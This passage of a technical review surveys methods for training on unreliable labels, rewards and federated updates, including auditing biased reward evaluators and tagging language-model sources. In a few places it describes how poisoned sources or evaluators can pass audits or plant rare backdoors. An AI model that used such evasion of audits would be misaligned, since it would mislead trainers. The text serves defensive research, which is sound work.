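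The solution has a simple form. Each source's weight is proportional to m_i × (c − d_i), where c is a cutoff that rises with λ, and any source with a discrepancy above the cutoff gets no weight. Suppose the reference set counts as an eleventh source with a discrepancy of 0, the three honest suppliers have discrepancies of 0.1 because of chance, and the seven biased ones have 0.5. With ten examples from each, the weights are:

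| λ | Reference data | Each honest supplier | Each biased supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 21% | 0% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 11.5% | 7.6% |

A very small λ means training on the reference data alone, and a very large one means merging everything.

### Two tests of discrepancy weighting

The first test was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using Amazon reviews of 957 products. Each product in turn was the target, with 100 of its reviews as reference data, 500 for testing, and 100 reviews of each of the other products as sources.

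| Method | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Discrepancy weighting | 0.289 |
| All data, standardised separately for each source | 0.298 |
| Reference data only | 0.301 |
| All data | 0.312 |
| Median of the sources' predicted probabilities | 0.325 |
| Median of the sources' model parameters | 0.329 |
| Robust loss on all data | 0.353 |

The robust loss follows the usual logistic loss up to a threshold and then grows more slowly. Its poor result is weak evidence against other robust losses, since Konstantinov and Lampert suspect that training stopped at a bad solution because this loss is not convex. The comparison with training on the reference data alone is sounder, but adding about 95,600 reviews lowered the error rate by only 1.2 percentage points.

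Nobody had corrupted these reviews, so the test measures how well the method finds relevant sources rather than truthful ones. A smaller experiment shows this more directly, with a book as the target and ten sources that mixed other books with unrelated products such as USB drives. Merging all the data worked worse as unrelated products replaced books. Discrepancy weighting did better than merging at every mixture, and its error rate approached that of training on the reference data alone when all ten sources were unrelated products.

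The second test did involve corruption. Konstantinov and Lampert divided photographs of animals into groups of 500, with one group as reference data and 59 as sources. They then corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways, such as shuffling the labels, setting every label to "yes" or blurring the images. They tested each type of corruption on 85 attributes, such as whether an animal is black, which gives 510 comparisons at each level of corruption. The table shows the number of comparisons in which discrepancy weighting was clearly better, meaning that the two methods' error bars did not overlap.

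| Corrupted sources, out of 59 | Better than reference data only | Better than all data | Better than a median of model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 115 | 179 |
| 30 | 487 | 370 | 432 |
| 50 | 442 | 468 | 502 |
| 55 | 325 | 479 | 503 |
| 59 | 0 | 484 | 497 |

Even when 55 of the 59 sources were corrupted, the four clean ones often made it worthwhile to use the sources as well as the reference data. When all 59 were corrupted, the method did about as well as using the reference data alone, which is the best result that could be expected. It was clearly worse than another method in only one comparison, though this count leaves out small losses.

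### Correcting labels with verified examples

Weighting each source can reduce the influence of bad labels but cannot repair them. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) proposes *gold loss correction*, which uses verified examples to estimate how often each class receives each wrong label. It then uses these estimates for forward correction, the method Zhang and Sabuncu tested.

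To build the table, the trainer first trains a classifier on the doubtful labels, so that it predicts the label an item would be given, even if that label is wrong. The trainer then runs the classifier on the verified examples of each class and averages the predicted probabilities. If verified memos average 60% for "memo" and 40% for "letter", those figures form the memo row of the table. The trainer then trains a second model on all the data, applying the table to its predictions only for doubtful examples. When this model confidently predicts "memo" for a doubtful example, the table converts that prediction to a 40% chance that the given label is "letter", so a mislabelled memo shifts the model less towards the wrong class.

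Hendrycks and colleagues varied the corruption from 0% to 100% and averaged the error rates. The table gives these averages in percent, with 5% of the training examples verified. In the one-directional case, each class flips to one other class.

| Data and errors | Verified examples only | No correction | Table from noisy labels | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 39.6 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 9.0 |
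| CIFAR-10, one-directional | 39.6 | 53.3 | 38.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 82.4 | 48.8 | 47.7 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100, one-directional | 82.4 | 62.1 | 61.6 | 27.1 |

On CIFAR-10, verified examples barely improved the correction of uniform errors but greatly improved the correction of one-directional errors. Even when most labels are wrong, a consistent error still reveals an item's class if the trainer knows which class the wrong label stands for.

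The gains were smaller when the label errors were less artificial. When the doubtful labels came from a weak classifier that was right 40% of the time, and 1% of CIFAR-10 was verified, the correction lowered the error rate only from 28.3% to 26.9%. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with labels from the web, the correction reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 79.0% when the table was estimated without verified labels.

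The method assumes that an item's appearance determines the chance of each wrong label, and that the true label adds no further information. This is reasonable because labellers usually don't know the true label. A single table for the whole collection averages over careful and careless sources, so a trainer with enough verified examples could estimate a separate table for each source.

### Reweighting by the direction of the gradient

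In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) set a new weight for every example at every training step. They take the dot product of the example's gradient and the average gradient of the verified examples. If it is positive, giving the example slightly more weight in the next update would lower the loss on the verified set. Examples with negative dot products get no weight, and the other weights are proportional to the dot products and add up to 1. If every dot product is negative, they skip the batch.

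This rule does not limit the effect of large errors. Suppose the estimate is 11, the verified values average 10, and a batch contains reports of 10.2, 12 and 2. The report of 12 gets no weight because it would raise the estimate, moving it further from 10. The other two would lower the estimate, with strengths of 0.8 and 9, so the report of 2 gets 92% of the weight even though it is badly wrong. That report will get no weight once the estimate falls below 10, but clipping would help until then.

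On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped uniformly, Ren and colleagues' method reached 86.9% accuracy with 1,000 verified images. Random weights reached 86.1% without any verified images, so most of the gain did not come from knowing which labels were right. The researchers suggest that random weights make memorisation harder.

The verified images mattered more when 40% of labels were changed to a single class. With ten verified images per class, the method scored 86.7% on CIFAR-10, while random weights scored 69.5% and ordinary training 59.5%. However, a much simpler approach, stopping ordinary training early and then continuing on the same verified images, scored 85.2%. On CIFAR-100, the method scored 59.3% and the simpler approach 55.2%. Reweighting also takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

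Hendrycks and colleagues compared reweighting with gold loss correction. Averaged over their tests on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 27.3% with reweighting and 6.9% with gold loss correction. On CIFAR-100, the error rate was 70.0% with reweighting, worse than the 54.4% with no protection. This may be partly because reweighting can only discard a wrong label, while gold loss correction uses a table of flip rates to get useful information from it. At the highest corruption levels in these tests, few correct labels were left for reweighting to select.

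### Scoring updates from many machines

*FLTrust* applies a similar idea to federated learning, and it also limits the length of each update. The server that combines the updates holds a small verified dataset and computes its own update on it in each round. It gives every machine's update a *trust score* based on how closely its direction matches that of the server's update. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server then rescales every machine's update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.

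Suppose the server's update is (1, 0) and three machines send (0.8, 0.6), (30, 40) and (−50, 0). Their trust scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Rescaling shortens the second update from length 50 to 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8), and the average of the first two, weighted by trust score, is about (0.71, 0.69). FLTrust thus combines a damping method (rescaling) with a credibility method (the trust score).

In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) tested the method against attackers who knew how it worked and designed their updates to defeat it. With fewer than 100 verified examples and attackers controlling 60% of the machines, the method's error rate on one version of MNIST was 4%, the same as for ordinary averaging with no attack.

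Cao and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the trained model can be from the best one, however many machines are malicious. The proof assumes that the problem is strongly convex and that the honest machines and the server draw their data from the same distribution. The limit on the final error shrinks as the server collects more verified examples, but not as the honest machines collect more data. The theorem therefore bounds the harm attackers can do, but it doesn't establish that using the other machines gives a better model than training on the server's data alone.

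### Auditing people who give rewards

All of these methods use verified examples of the task itself. Rewards are harder to verify, since a complete account of what the user wants may not exist. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) proposes *Epistemic Source Alignment*, which checks evaluators, the people or programs that supply rewards, against a few easily verified facts, such as a safety rule. The agent uses these facts only to decide which evaluators to believe, not to learn its task.

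They first show what happens without such a check. Suppose the action with the highest average feedback is worse than the truly best action by Δ per step. Over T steps, a learner that succeeds in maximising the average feedback then has a total regret, measured in true reward, of at least

T × Δ − O(√(T ln T))

where the last term grows much more slowly than T. For example, action A is worth 1 and action B is worth 0, but eight of ten evaluators report these values the wrong way round. The average feedback is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The learner soon chooses B almost every time and loses about 1 per step for as long as it runs.

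The result follows almost directly from its assumption, because an agent that learns to maximise the wrong signal will keep choosing the wrong action. It does not require a biased majority, since the average also favours B if just one evaluator out of ten gives B a reward of 100. Using the median would solve the problem in that case, but not with eight biased evaluators.

Epistemic Source Alignment begins with equal weights. At each step, the agent performs an audit with a fixed probability, usually 10%. In an audit it obtains the verified value z, compares it with the reward y that each evaluator reported, and updates the evaluator's weight:

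new weight = old weight × e^(−η|y − z|)

The trainer chooses the rate η, which must be positive. The agent then rescales the weights so they add up to 1 and learns from the weighted average of the reported rewards.

### How fast the weights change

The speed depends on the *margin* γ, by which the average audit error of even the best biased evaluator exceeds that of the worst truthful one. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that after t audits, the total weight of the biased evaluators is at most

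(number of biased evaluators/number of truthful evaluators) × e^(−ηγt)

With eight biased and two truthful evaluators, a rate of 0.5 and a margin of 2, this is 4 × e^(−t). The first few values exceed 1 and say nothing, but the calculation behind the bound also gives the share of weight on the biased evaluators when every audit shows exactly this margin:

| Audits | Weight on the biased evaluators |
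|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 6.8% |
| 5 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 0.98% |

If the agent audits 10% of its steps, six audits take about sixty steps. The number of audits needed is inversely proportional to the margin, so a margin of 0.2 would require sixty audits.

The margin is the average error of biased reports minus that of honest reports. Honest evaluators also make errors, so a margin of 2 is not the same as a bias of 2. In the ten-supplier example, honest reports differ from the true value by 0.80 on average and biased reports by 2.02, so the margin is 1.22. With seven biased suppliers, about nine exact audits would reduce their weight to below 1%.

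The rule can also favour the wrong source, because it penalises random errors as heavily as systematic ones. In the earlier example, one supplier's reports average the true value with a standard deviation of 3, and the other's are on average 2 too high with a standard deviation of 1. Their average audit errors, ignoring sign, are 2.39 and 2.02. After about 25 audits, the unbiased supplier would typically have less than 1% of the weight. Ghasemi and Crowley exclude this case by assuming a positive margin. A trainer who cannot make that assumption should average each source's signed errors. Over 25 audits, the unbiased supplier's average would be near zero, with a standard error of 0.6, while the biased supplier's would stay close to 2.

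Audits can be noisy too. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that an evaluator loses influence if its bias is more than twice the average audit noise σ. They argue that strategic evaluators must therefore become nearly truthful to keep their influence. But a bias of up to 2σ may be large enough to change which action looks best, so the argument is reassuring only if the audits are precise.

### Three simulations

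All three simulations have a biased majority of 80%.

The first is a 10 × 10 grid in which the agent should reach a goal worth 20 and avoid lava worth −50. One square contains "candy" that is worth nothing, but the biased evaluators report a reward of 10 for candy and only −1 for lava. Agents that used the mean or the median of the rewards learned to seek the candy, while the agent with audits learned to reach the goal.

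The second is Hopper, a standard simulation of a one-legged robot that should move forward quickly. The biased evaluators penalised movement. An agent trained on the mean reward learned to stand still, while the agent with audits did about as well as one trained on the true reward.

In the third, the agent chose among ten actions at each of 5,000 steps, on the advice of ten evaluators. Dawid and Skene's method had the same steadily growing regret as the plain average, because both follow a consistent majority. With audits, regret grew more and more slowly. In a further version, some evaluators adjusted their bias to regain influence, and the audits reduced that bias to almost nothing. In another, bias spread between evaluators through a network, and the audits moved weight away from evaluators as they became biased.

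Ghasemi and Crowley then varied the biased share in the third simulation.

| Biased evaluators | Dawid and Skene's method | Epistemic Source Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | low regret | slightly higher regret |
| 20% | low regret | low regret |
| 40% | some increase in regret | low regret |
| 60% and 80% | fails | low regret |
| 100% | fails | fails |

The theory of agreement methods predicts the change at one half. The audit results are less informative than they look, because the set-up made the biased evaluators easy to catch. In the grid, the audit described in the paper applies only to lava, where the biased evaluators report −1 instead of −50. With a rate of 0.5, a single audit multiplies their weight by e^(−24.5), or about 2 × 10^(−11). In Hopper, the text describes a simple check on whether the robot is making progress, but the list of settings gives the true reward as the audit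 signal. That agent could check its evaluators against the true reward on a tenth of its steps, which a trainer with human evaluators could not do.

These tests are also small, with five to twenty runs each. They used programmed evaluators rather than people or a language model, whose errors are less regular.

### Sources that pass the audit

An audit provides evidence only about the questions it covers. If the biased evaluators in the grid had reported lava correctly and lied only about the candy, they would have passed the safety check and kept 80% of the weight, and the agent would have gone for the candy. The same could happen without intent to deceive. A labeller may be reliable on clearly printed documents but guess at the rest, and an audit of only the clear ones would miss the guessing.

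The best protection is to audit a random sample of the items the source supplies for training, and to keep the source from learning which ones are audited. As in a first audit of the data, a few dozen random checks will usually expose a source that is often wrong, but not one that plants a rare backdoor. For rewards, the trainer may be unable to audit at random, because Epistemic Source Alignment is meant for tasks in which only a few special facts are easy to verify.

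Another weakness appears when every source is bad. Ghasemi and Crowley report that with 100% biased evaluators, all the weights fall to zero and the agent behaves as if it had no information. But their algorithm rescales the weights to add up to 1 after each audit, so they cannot all fall to zero. The agent would give most weight to whichever evaluators had the smallest errors, however large those were. FLTrust also rescales its weights, but it gives no weight to a machine whose update opposes the server's. Discrepancy weighting includes the reference data as a source, so the method can still use that data when every other source is bad. For rewards, a trainer could set a maximum average audit error and stop training if every evaluator exceeds it.

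Rescaling causes a milder problem among honest sources. Their audit errors differ by chance, and the rule compounds these differences with every audit. With a rate of 0.5 and reports that have a standard deviation of 1, one of two equally good sources will more often than not have over ten times the other's weight after a hundred audits. The estimate then loses much of the benefit of averaging. Stopping the audits early or lowering the rate over time would reduce this effect.

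### When the reference data are wrong or unrepresentative

Every method that relies on reference data inherits errors in that data. Suppose only three of the ten suppliers report values that are 2 too high, but the trainer's own instrument also reads 2 too high. The reference average is then about 12, so the trainer keeps the three biased suppliers and rejects the seven honest ones. The final estimate is about 12, while the plain mean of all the reports would have been 10.6. If the audits were wrong in this way, the exponential rule would make the same mistake as quickly as it corrects one when the audits are right.

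Random mistakes in the reference data do much less harm. Suppose labellers call 40% of memos "letter" but never call a letter "memo", and a tenth of the examples the trainer verified as memos are letters. Gold loss correction would estimate the memo row as 54% "memo" and 46% "letter", instead of 60% and 40%. The correction would be slightly too strong but still useful.

The result is much worse if the verifier makes the same mistake as the labellers. Suppose the 40% of memos that labellers call "letter" are exactly those with a letterhead, and the verifier calls them letters too. The only examples verified as memos are then those without a letterhead, which the labellers got right. The estimated table shows no errors, so the method leaves every wrong label in place. More examples from the same verifier would not reveal the problem.

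Correct reference data can still mislead if they cover only part of the task. In the earlier example, adults average 10 and children 14. If all the verified patients are adults and the current estimate is 11, the server's update in FLTrust points down and the children's hospitals' updates point up. FLTrust therefore gives these hospitals a trust score of zero, although their data are correct. Konstantinov and Lampert assume that the reference data come from the distribution on which the model will be used. Ignoring the children's hospitals is right if the model will be used only for adults, but if it will also be used for children, the reference data must include them.

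Small reference sets have gaps even when the trainer draws them at random. A class that makes up 1% of the data is missing from a random sample of 100 examples 37% of the time. Gold loss correction cannot estimate a row for a class with no verified examples, and the verified set gives a reweighting method no evidence that examples of that class are useful. Ren and colleagues found that with no label errors, their method did slightly worse than ordinary training, which they attribute to the chance make-up of the verified set. Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust works well as long as the server's data do not differ too much from the overall data, so it tolerates some imbalance. A trainer can prevent the worst gaps by sampling a fixed number of verified examples from each important group, but has to know the groups in advance.

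If most sources disagree with the reference data in the same direction, either the sources or the reference data may be wrong, and comparing them further cannot show which. Before rejecting most of the sources, the trainer should therefore recheck some of the disputed items with a different instrument or a person who has not seen the first answers.

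## Estimating credibility from the learner's own behaviour

Trainers often have little reference data, especially for rewards, but they can instead look for signs of bad data in the training run itself. A wrong label usually conflicts with what the model learns from other examples, which affects how the model's predictions for that example change during training. Low-loss selection uses those predictions from a single point in training, while other methods track each example, or each state an agent visits, over many updates.

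### Following each example through training

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) record the probability a model gives to an example's label after each pass through the data. The average of these probabilities is the example's *confidence*, and their standard deviation is its *variability*. An example with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 is easy to learn, one with 0.20, 0.90 and 0.40 is ambiguous, and one with 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08 is hard to learn and may be mislabelled.

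To test this, they flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the model must choose which of two words fills a gap. Confidence fell sharply on the flipped examples, and a simple classifier that used only confidence separated them from unflipped ones without error. However, they had flipped only examples the model originally found easy, which probably made the flips easier to detect.

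On the original labels, the same classifier flagged just 31 examples. Two of the researchers relabelled samples without seeing the labels, and judged 67% of the flagged examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. Low confidence is therefore good evidence of a problem, but if the 13% is representative, the method missed about 5,000 doubtful examples.

Low confidence is also a poor reason to delete an example. A model trained only on the third of WinoGrande with the lowest confidence scored 87.2% on an independently written test. Training on all the data gave 86.0%, and training on a random third gave 85.6%.

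*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracks the *margin*, which is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other class. If a picture of a bird is labelled "dog", training on it raises its "dog" score, while training on correctly labelled birds raises its "bird" score. The "bird" score stays higher for most of training, so the margin is negative. The method averages the margin over all passes through the data, because the margin at a single pass fluctuates too much to separate right labels from wrong ones reliably.

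To find a cutoff, the trainer gives some randomly chosen examples the label of an invented class. The model can learn these labels only by memorising them, so the examples' margins resemble those of mislabelled data. The method flags any remaining example whose average margin is at or below the 99th percentile of the average margins in the invented class. A second run gives the invented label to different examples, so that those used in the first run can also be checked.

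The table shows test error in percent when 40% of the labels are wrong. In the one-directional case, each wrong label is always the class that follows the true one in a fixed order.

| Data and errors | All examples | Flagged examples removed | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 43.3 | 12.5 | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10, one-directional | 43.7 | 41.3 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 62.5 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
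| CIFAR-100, one-directional | 61.8 | 59.8 | 38.8 |

The method almost eliminates the harm from uniform errors but barely reduces the harm from one-directional ones. To see why, suppose the model has learned how often each label appears on pictures of birds, but has not memorised individual pictures. The margin is then the logarithm of the ratio of two frequencies. Under uniform errors, 60% of birds have the right label and each wrong label appears on about 4%, so a mislabelled bird has a margin of about −2.6. Invented labels, which are given to one picture in eleven, have a margin of about −1.8, so the mislabelled bird falls below them. When all the wrong labels are "dog", a mislabelled bird has a margin of only −0.4, well above that of the invented labels. The actual cutoff is higher than −1.8, which may be why the method still worked with 20% one-directional errors, reducing the model's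 error on CIFAR-10 from 23.7% to 10.3%.

### The Monitor-Trust-Regulator method

Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea in reinforcement learning. Their method weights each experience, which consists of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, by how steadily the agent's behaviour has developed. It has three parts:

1. The *monitor* measures three things over the last 50 updates. *Policy drift* is how far the action probabilities in a state have moved. *Action consensus* is how consistently the agent prefers the same action there. *Entropy variance* is how much the agent's uncertainty about its action fluctuates.
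2. The *trust estimator* fits two overlapping bell curves to these measurements every 1,000 steps and treats one group as stable. An experience's trust is the probability that it belongs to the stable group.
3. The *regulator* multiplies the experience's policy loss by its trust.

Suppose the weights depend only on drift. The stable group has an average drift of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and an equally large unstable group averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01. An experience with a drift of 0.01 then gets a weight of 0.94, and one with a drift of 0.02 gets 0.31. The weights can rise later, so an early misjudgement need not be permanent. Zhang and colleagues found that refitting the groups too often made the weights noisy, while refitting too rarely made them slow to adjust when the rewards changed.

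They added the method to PPO and tested it on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for running forward. Each agent trained for 300,000 steps, and the results are averages over five random seeds, with the reported spreads in brackets. In the first test, random values replaced 30% of all rewards. In the second, the same replacement happened only in certain states.

| Corrupted rewards | Measure | Plain PPO | PPO with trust weights |
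|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, in any state | mean return | 804.6 (136.6) | 854.4 (103.3) |
| 30%, in any state | worst case | 383.1 | 633.5 |
| 30%, in certain states only | mean return | 1,054.0 (181.6) | 1,914.3 (158.4) |

The version in the first test left out action consensus. A simpler version that used only policy drift had a slightly lower mean return (836.5) but a better worst case (710.7), so adding a second measure to policy drift does not clearly help.

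### How much the reward tests show

The gain in mean return in the first test could easily be chance. If the spreads are standard deviations across five seeds, the difference of 50 has a standard error of about 77. The improvement in the worst case is larger but hard to interpret. The paper describes the spread as variation between seeds in one place and as variation over the last ten evaluations in another. Plain PPO's worst case is also 3.1 spreads below its mean, but no value among five can be more than two standard deviations from their mean, so the worst case and the spread must come from different sets of measurements.

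This test is also weak evidence about deception. If m is the average random reward, replacing 30% of rewards at random changes the expected reward from r to 0.7r + 0.3m. A HalfCheetah episode always lasts 1,000 steps, so the 0.3m terms add the same constant to every policy's expected return. Two policies with true returns of 1,000 and 800 have expected observed returns of 700 and 560, plus that constant, so the better policy still scores higher. The random rewards slow learning by adding noise, but they don't favour the wrong behaviour. In tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls, the extra 0.3m per step would matter, because it would reward or punish staying upright. Zhang and colleagues report better returns on one such task, Walker2d, but give no figures.

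In language models, consistent reward errors can distort training updates much more than random ones. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the average updates under corrupted and correct rewards for models solving mathematics problems. Their measure is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. With 20% of rewards flipped at random, it was 1 within the margin of error. When they flipped the same share by a rule, marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, it fell to 0.29. When they flipped about 30% by this rule, it fell to −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from correct answers.

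*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about programs that check answers. A checker's errors mainly slow learning if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but if it accepts wrong answers more often, the model learns the wrong behaviour.

Corruption confined to certain states is a better test, because it can change which behaviour looks best. Suppose the true reward is 2 per step inside the affected region and 1.5 outside, and the random rewards average zero. The average observed reward inside the region is then 1.4, so the agent would learn to avoid the better region. The measured gain of 860 is also about eight standard errors, if the spreads are across seeds.

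The three measurements may explain why the method did so much better here. As Zhang and colleagues describe them, they depend on the state and the agent's policy there, not on the individual reward. Two visits to the same state, one with a true reward and one with a random replacement, would get nearly the same weight if they happened close together. The weights can therefore reduce the influence of certain states when the false rewards are confined to them, but they do little to distinguish true rewards from false ones when any reward may be false.

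The comparison with plain PPO cannot confirm this explanation, because trust weights below 1 also make the policy updates smaller, which might help even if the weights were unrelated to the corruption. In Ren and colleagues' image tests, random weights produced most of the gain. Useful controls would be PPO with a lower learning rate, PPO with the same trust weights shuffled among experiences, and both methods with clean rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) has a fuller design, with separate runs for clean, noisy and corrected rewards that show how much of the lost performance the correction recovers.

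Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing consistently false rewards when they reversed the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training. Average trust fell during this period and recovered after the true rewards returned. But they report no returns for this run, so it is unclear whether the agent performed any better. Trust also rose gradually in a run with unbiased noise, so part of the later rise may simply reflect training settling. An agent trained on reversed rewards could steadily learn to run backwards, and the method increases trust when learning is steady.

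### The test with wrong labels

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small network to sort images into ten classes. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, they relabelled every "3" as "8" and every "5" as "6", then restored the correct labels. They recorded the network's average *entropy* but did not use it to weight the examples. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is zero when the network gives one class all the probability and 2.3 when it gives all ten classes the same probability.

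Entropy separated the biased steps from the clean ones with an *AUROC* of 0.81, meaning that a randomly chosen biased step had an 81% chance of getting a higher warning score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

All the biased steps came first, which is a problem because networks usually start uncertain and become more confident as they learn, whether or not any labels are wrong. A measure that fell at every step would have an AUROC of 1 in this test, even if every label were correct. The test needs a control run with clean labels and a second run with the wrong labels in the middle of training.

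Entropy stayed low after the correct labels returned, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the early errors had a lasting effect on the network. But the network reached about 98% accuracy on clean test images, and a network that accurate should be confident, so its entropy should be low anyway. They also interpret entropy inconsistently, treating high entropy as the warning sign when they compute the AUROC but low entropy as one when they argue for a lasting effect.

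### Correcting labels from a model's own answers

Signals from training have worked better in some recent experiments with language models. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, trained models on mathematics problems, rewarding each answer that matched the stored one. If the stored answer is wrong and the model never produces it, no attempt earns a reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model sometimes produces that wrong answer, training makes it more likely.

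*Online Label Refinement* has the model attempt each problem several times in every pass through the data and records the most common answer. After a few passes, it replaces the problem's stored answer with this one if the share of attempts that give the most common answer has been rising and this answer has also been the most common over past passes.

When half the stored answers were replaced with the model's own mistakes, the method raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 35.5% to 41.9%. With wrong answers the model was unlikely to produce, the score rose from 36.1% to 44.9%. Selecting low-loss examples lowered the score in the first case to 18.1%, below the model's 24.8% before training. In this kind of training, a low loss often means that the model's attempts were all correct or all wrong, so it learns little from the example.

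Changing the learning algorithm may not be enough. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that five modified algorithms did no better than the standard one on data with confirmed label errors.

According to Yang and colleagues' theory, correct answers should emerge despite wrong labels if three conditions hold. The model must initially give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label, learning from correctly labelled problems must help on the mislabelled ones, and the share of wrong labels must stay below a limit that depends on how much this helps. With 90% of the stored answers replaced by the model's own mistakes, the method scored 25.1%, hardly better than no training.

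### Why a consistent falsehood can look well learned

All these methods detect disagreement, either between examples or between one stage of training and another. The test with relabelled digits shows what happens when there is none. Suppose labellers call some share of 3s "8", and the network learns to match the frequency of each label on pictures of 3s. Its entropy on those pictures is then:

| Share of 3s labelled "8" | Entropy |
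|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0 |

The network is most uncertain when half the labels are wrong, and it is as confident when all of them are wrong as when all are right. If 90% of the labels were wrong, the few correctly labelled 3s would have low confidence and negative margins, so a trainer who removed the worst-looking examples would remove the correct ones.

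Online Label Refinement has the same weakness. If training strengthens a model's misconception, the wrong answer becomes more common and stays the most common, so it meets both conditions and can replace a correct label. This may be rare in mathematics. Wilson and colleagues found that when models' majority answers were wrong, the errors in the updates pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled. They expect larger problems in fields with widely shared misconceptions, or when training repeats the same questions. Even in their experiment, a model trained on its majority answers ended with a majority-vote accuracy of 77.2% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 84.5% for one trained on correct answers.

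Another problem with the Monitor-Trust-Regulator method is that it always divides experiences into two groups. If every reward is false in the same way, the experiences that look more stable will still get most of the weight. If every reward is true, the agent will still give less weight to experiences from the states where its behaviour is changing fastest, which may be where it has most to learn.

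A trainer can avoid some of these problems by using the signals to choose which examples to verify, instead of weighting or deleting examples automatically. The WinoGrande results suggest that checking the flagged examples first finds errors faster. The trainer should also check some of the examples that the model learned easily, because a consistent falsehood would be among them.

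## Telling a language model where its data come from

A trainer who distrusts a source can delete its text or give it less weight. With a language model, the trainer can also keep the text and write the name of its source in front of it. The model can then learn what the source claims and, if the training data contain any evidence of the source's reliability, how far to believe those claims.

The usual ways to handle an unreliable website, deleting it or giving it a lower weight, both waste information. If a fifth of the site's claims are false, deleting it also removes the four-fifths that are true. Lowering its weight, as discrepancy weighting does, reduces the influence of its true and false claims equally. A false claim that no other document contradicts still moves the model in the same direction, so the model may learn it anyway, only more slowly.

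Suppose three of the ten suppliers report 2 too high, and the model receives each supplier's name as a source mark. It can then fit a separate value for each supplier. It will predict about 12 for the three biased suppliers and about 10 for the others, and the biased reports will no longer affect the honest suppliers' values. But if someone asks for the quantity itself, the names don't show which of the ten values is correct. The trainer still needs outside evidence, such as verified measurements with their own source mark.

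People usually ask a language model questions without naming a source. A mark in the training data therefore protects against false text only if it changes the model's answers to questions that don't include the mark.

### Tags on true and false statements

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented sources in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, or aliases. They then fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen", and on definitions, which state who an alias is. Each definition began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings, so the model could not have learned what either tag meant before fine-tuning.

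The experiment had two stages:

1. For 1,000 people, the definition carried the first tag and was true. If it said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. For another 1,000, the definition carried the second tag and was false. If it said that abc was Socrates, the answers about abc fitted someone else.
2. The model then trained on definitions of new aliases, about 320 with each tag, and saw no questions about them.

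Finally, the researchers asked questions about the new aliases, without any tags, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the alias's definition. The model answered correctly more often for aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The second stage contained no evidence about which definitions were true, so the model must have learned in the first stage to treat the two tags differently.

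Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant", based on 20 runs. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although accuracy was lower overall. But on that test, a third tag that the model had never seen before did better than the reliable one. The model had learned to discount the unreliable tag, but not to give the reliable tag more weight than an unfamiliar one. The researchers could not explain this, and the reliable tag did do better than the unfamiliar one when they combined the two stages into one.

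They also varied how reliable the tags were. The tag made no difference when half the definitions with each tag were true, and its effect grew as the tags became more informative. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the source's record outweighed direct evidence about a definition. The model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false ones.

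The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was larger in bigger models. It also appeared in other language models and in an image classifier, though the results for one model, T5-3B, were unclear. In most tests, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. All these experiments used small artificial datasets.

### How a tag can change learning

The training loss on the definitions was almost the same for both tags. The model had learned to reproduce the unreliable definitions about as well as the reliable ones, but it used the unreliable ones less when answering questions. A method that weights examples by their loss would have treated the two groups alike.

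Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest an explanation based on gradients. If a training step follows the gradient of a definition, g_d, the loss on a related question, whose gradient is g_q, changes by approximately

−α × (g_d · g_q)

where α is the learning rate. The larger the dot product, the more the model's answers improve after it reads the definition. Ren and colleagues compute a similar dot product to weight examples. Here nobody computes it, but the first stage of training seems to have made it larger for definitions with the reliable tag. Their gradients pointed more nearly in the same direction as those of the matching questions, and they were also longer. Clipping would therefore shorten the gradients of the trusted definitions more.

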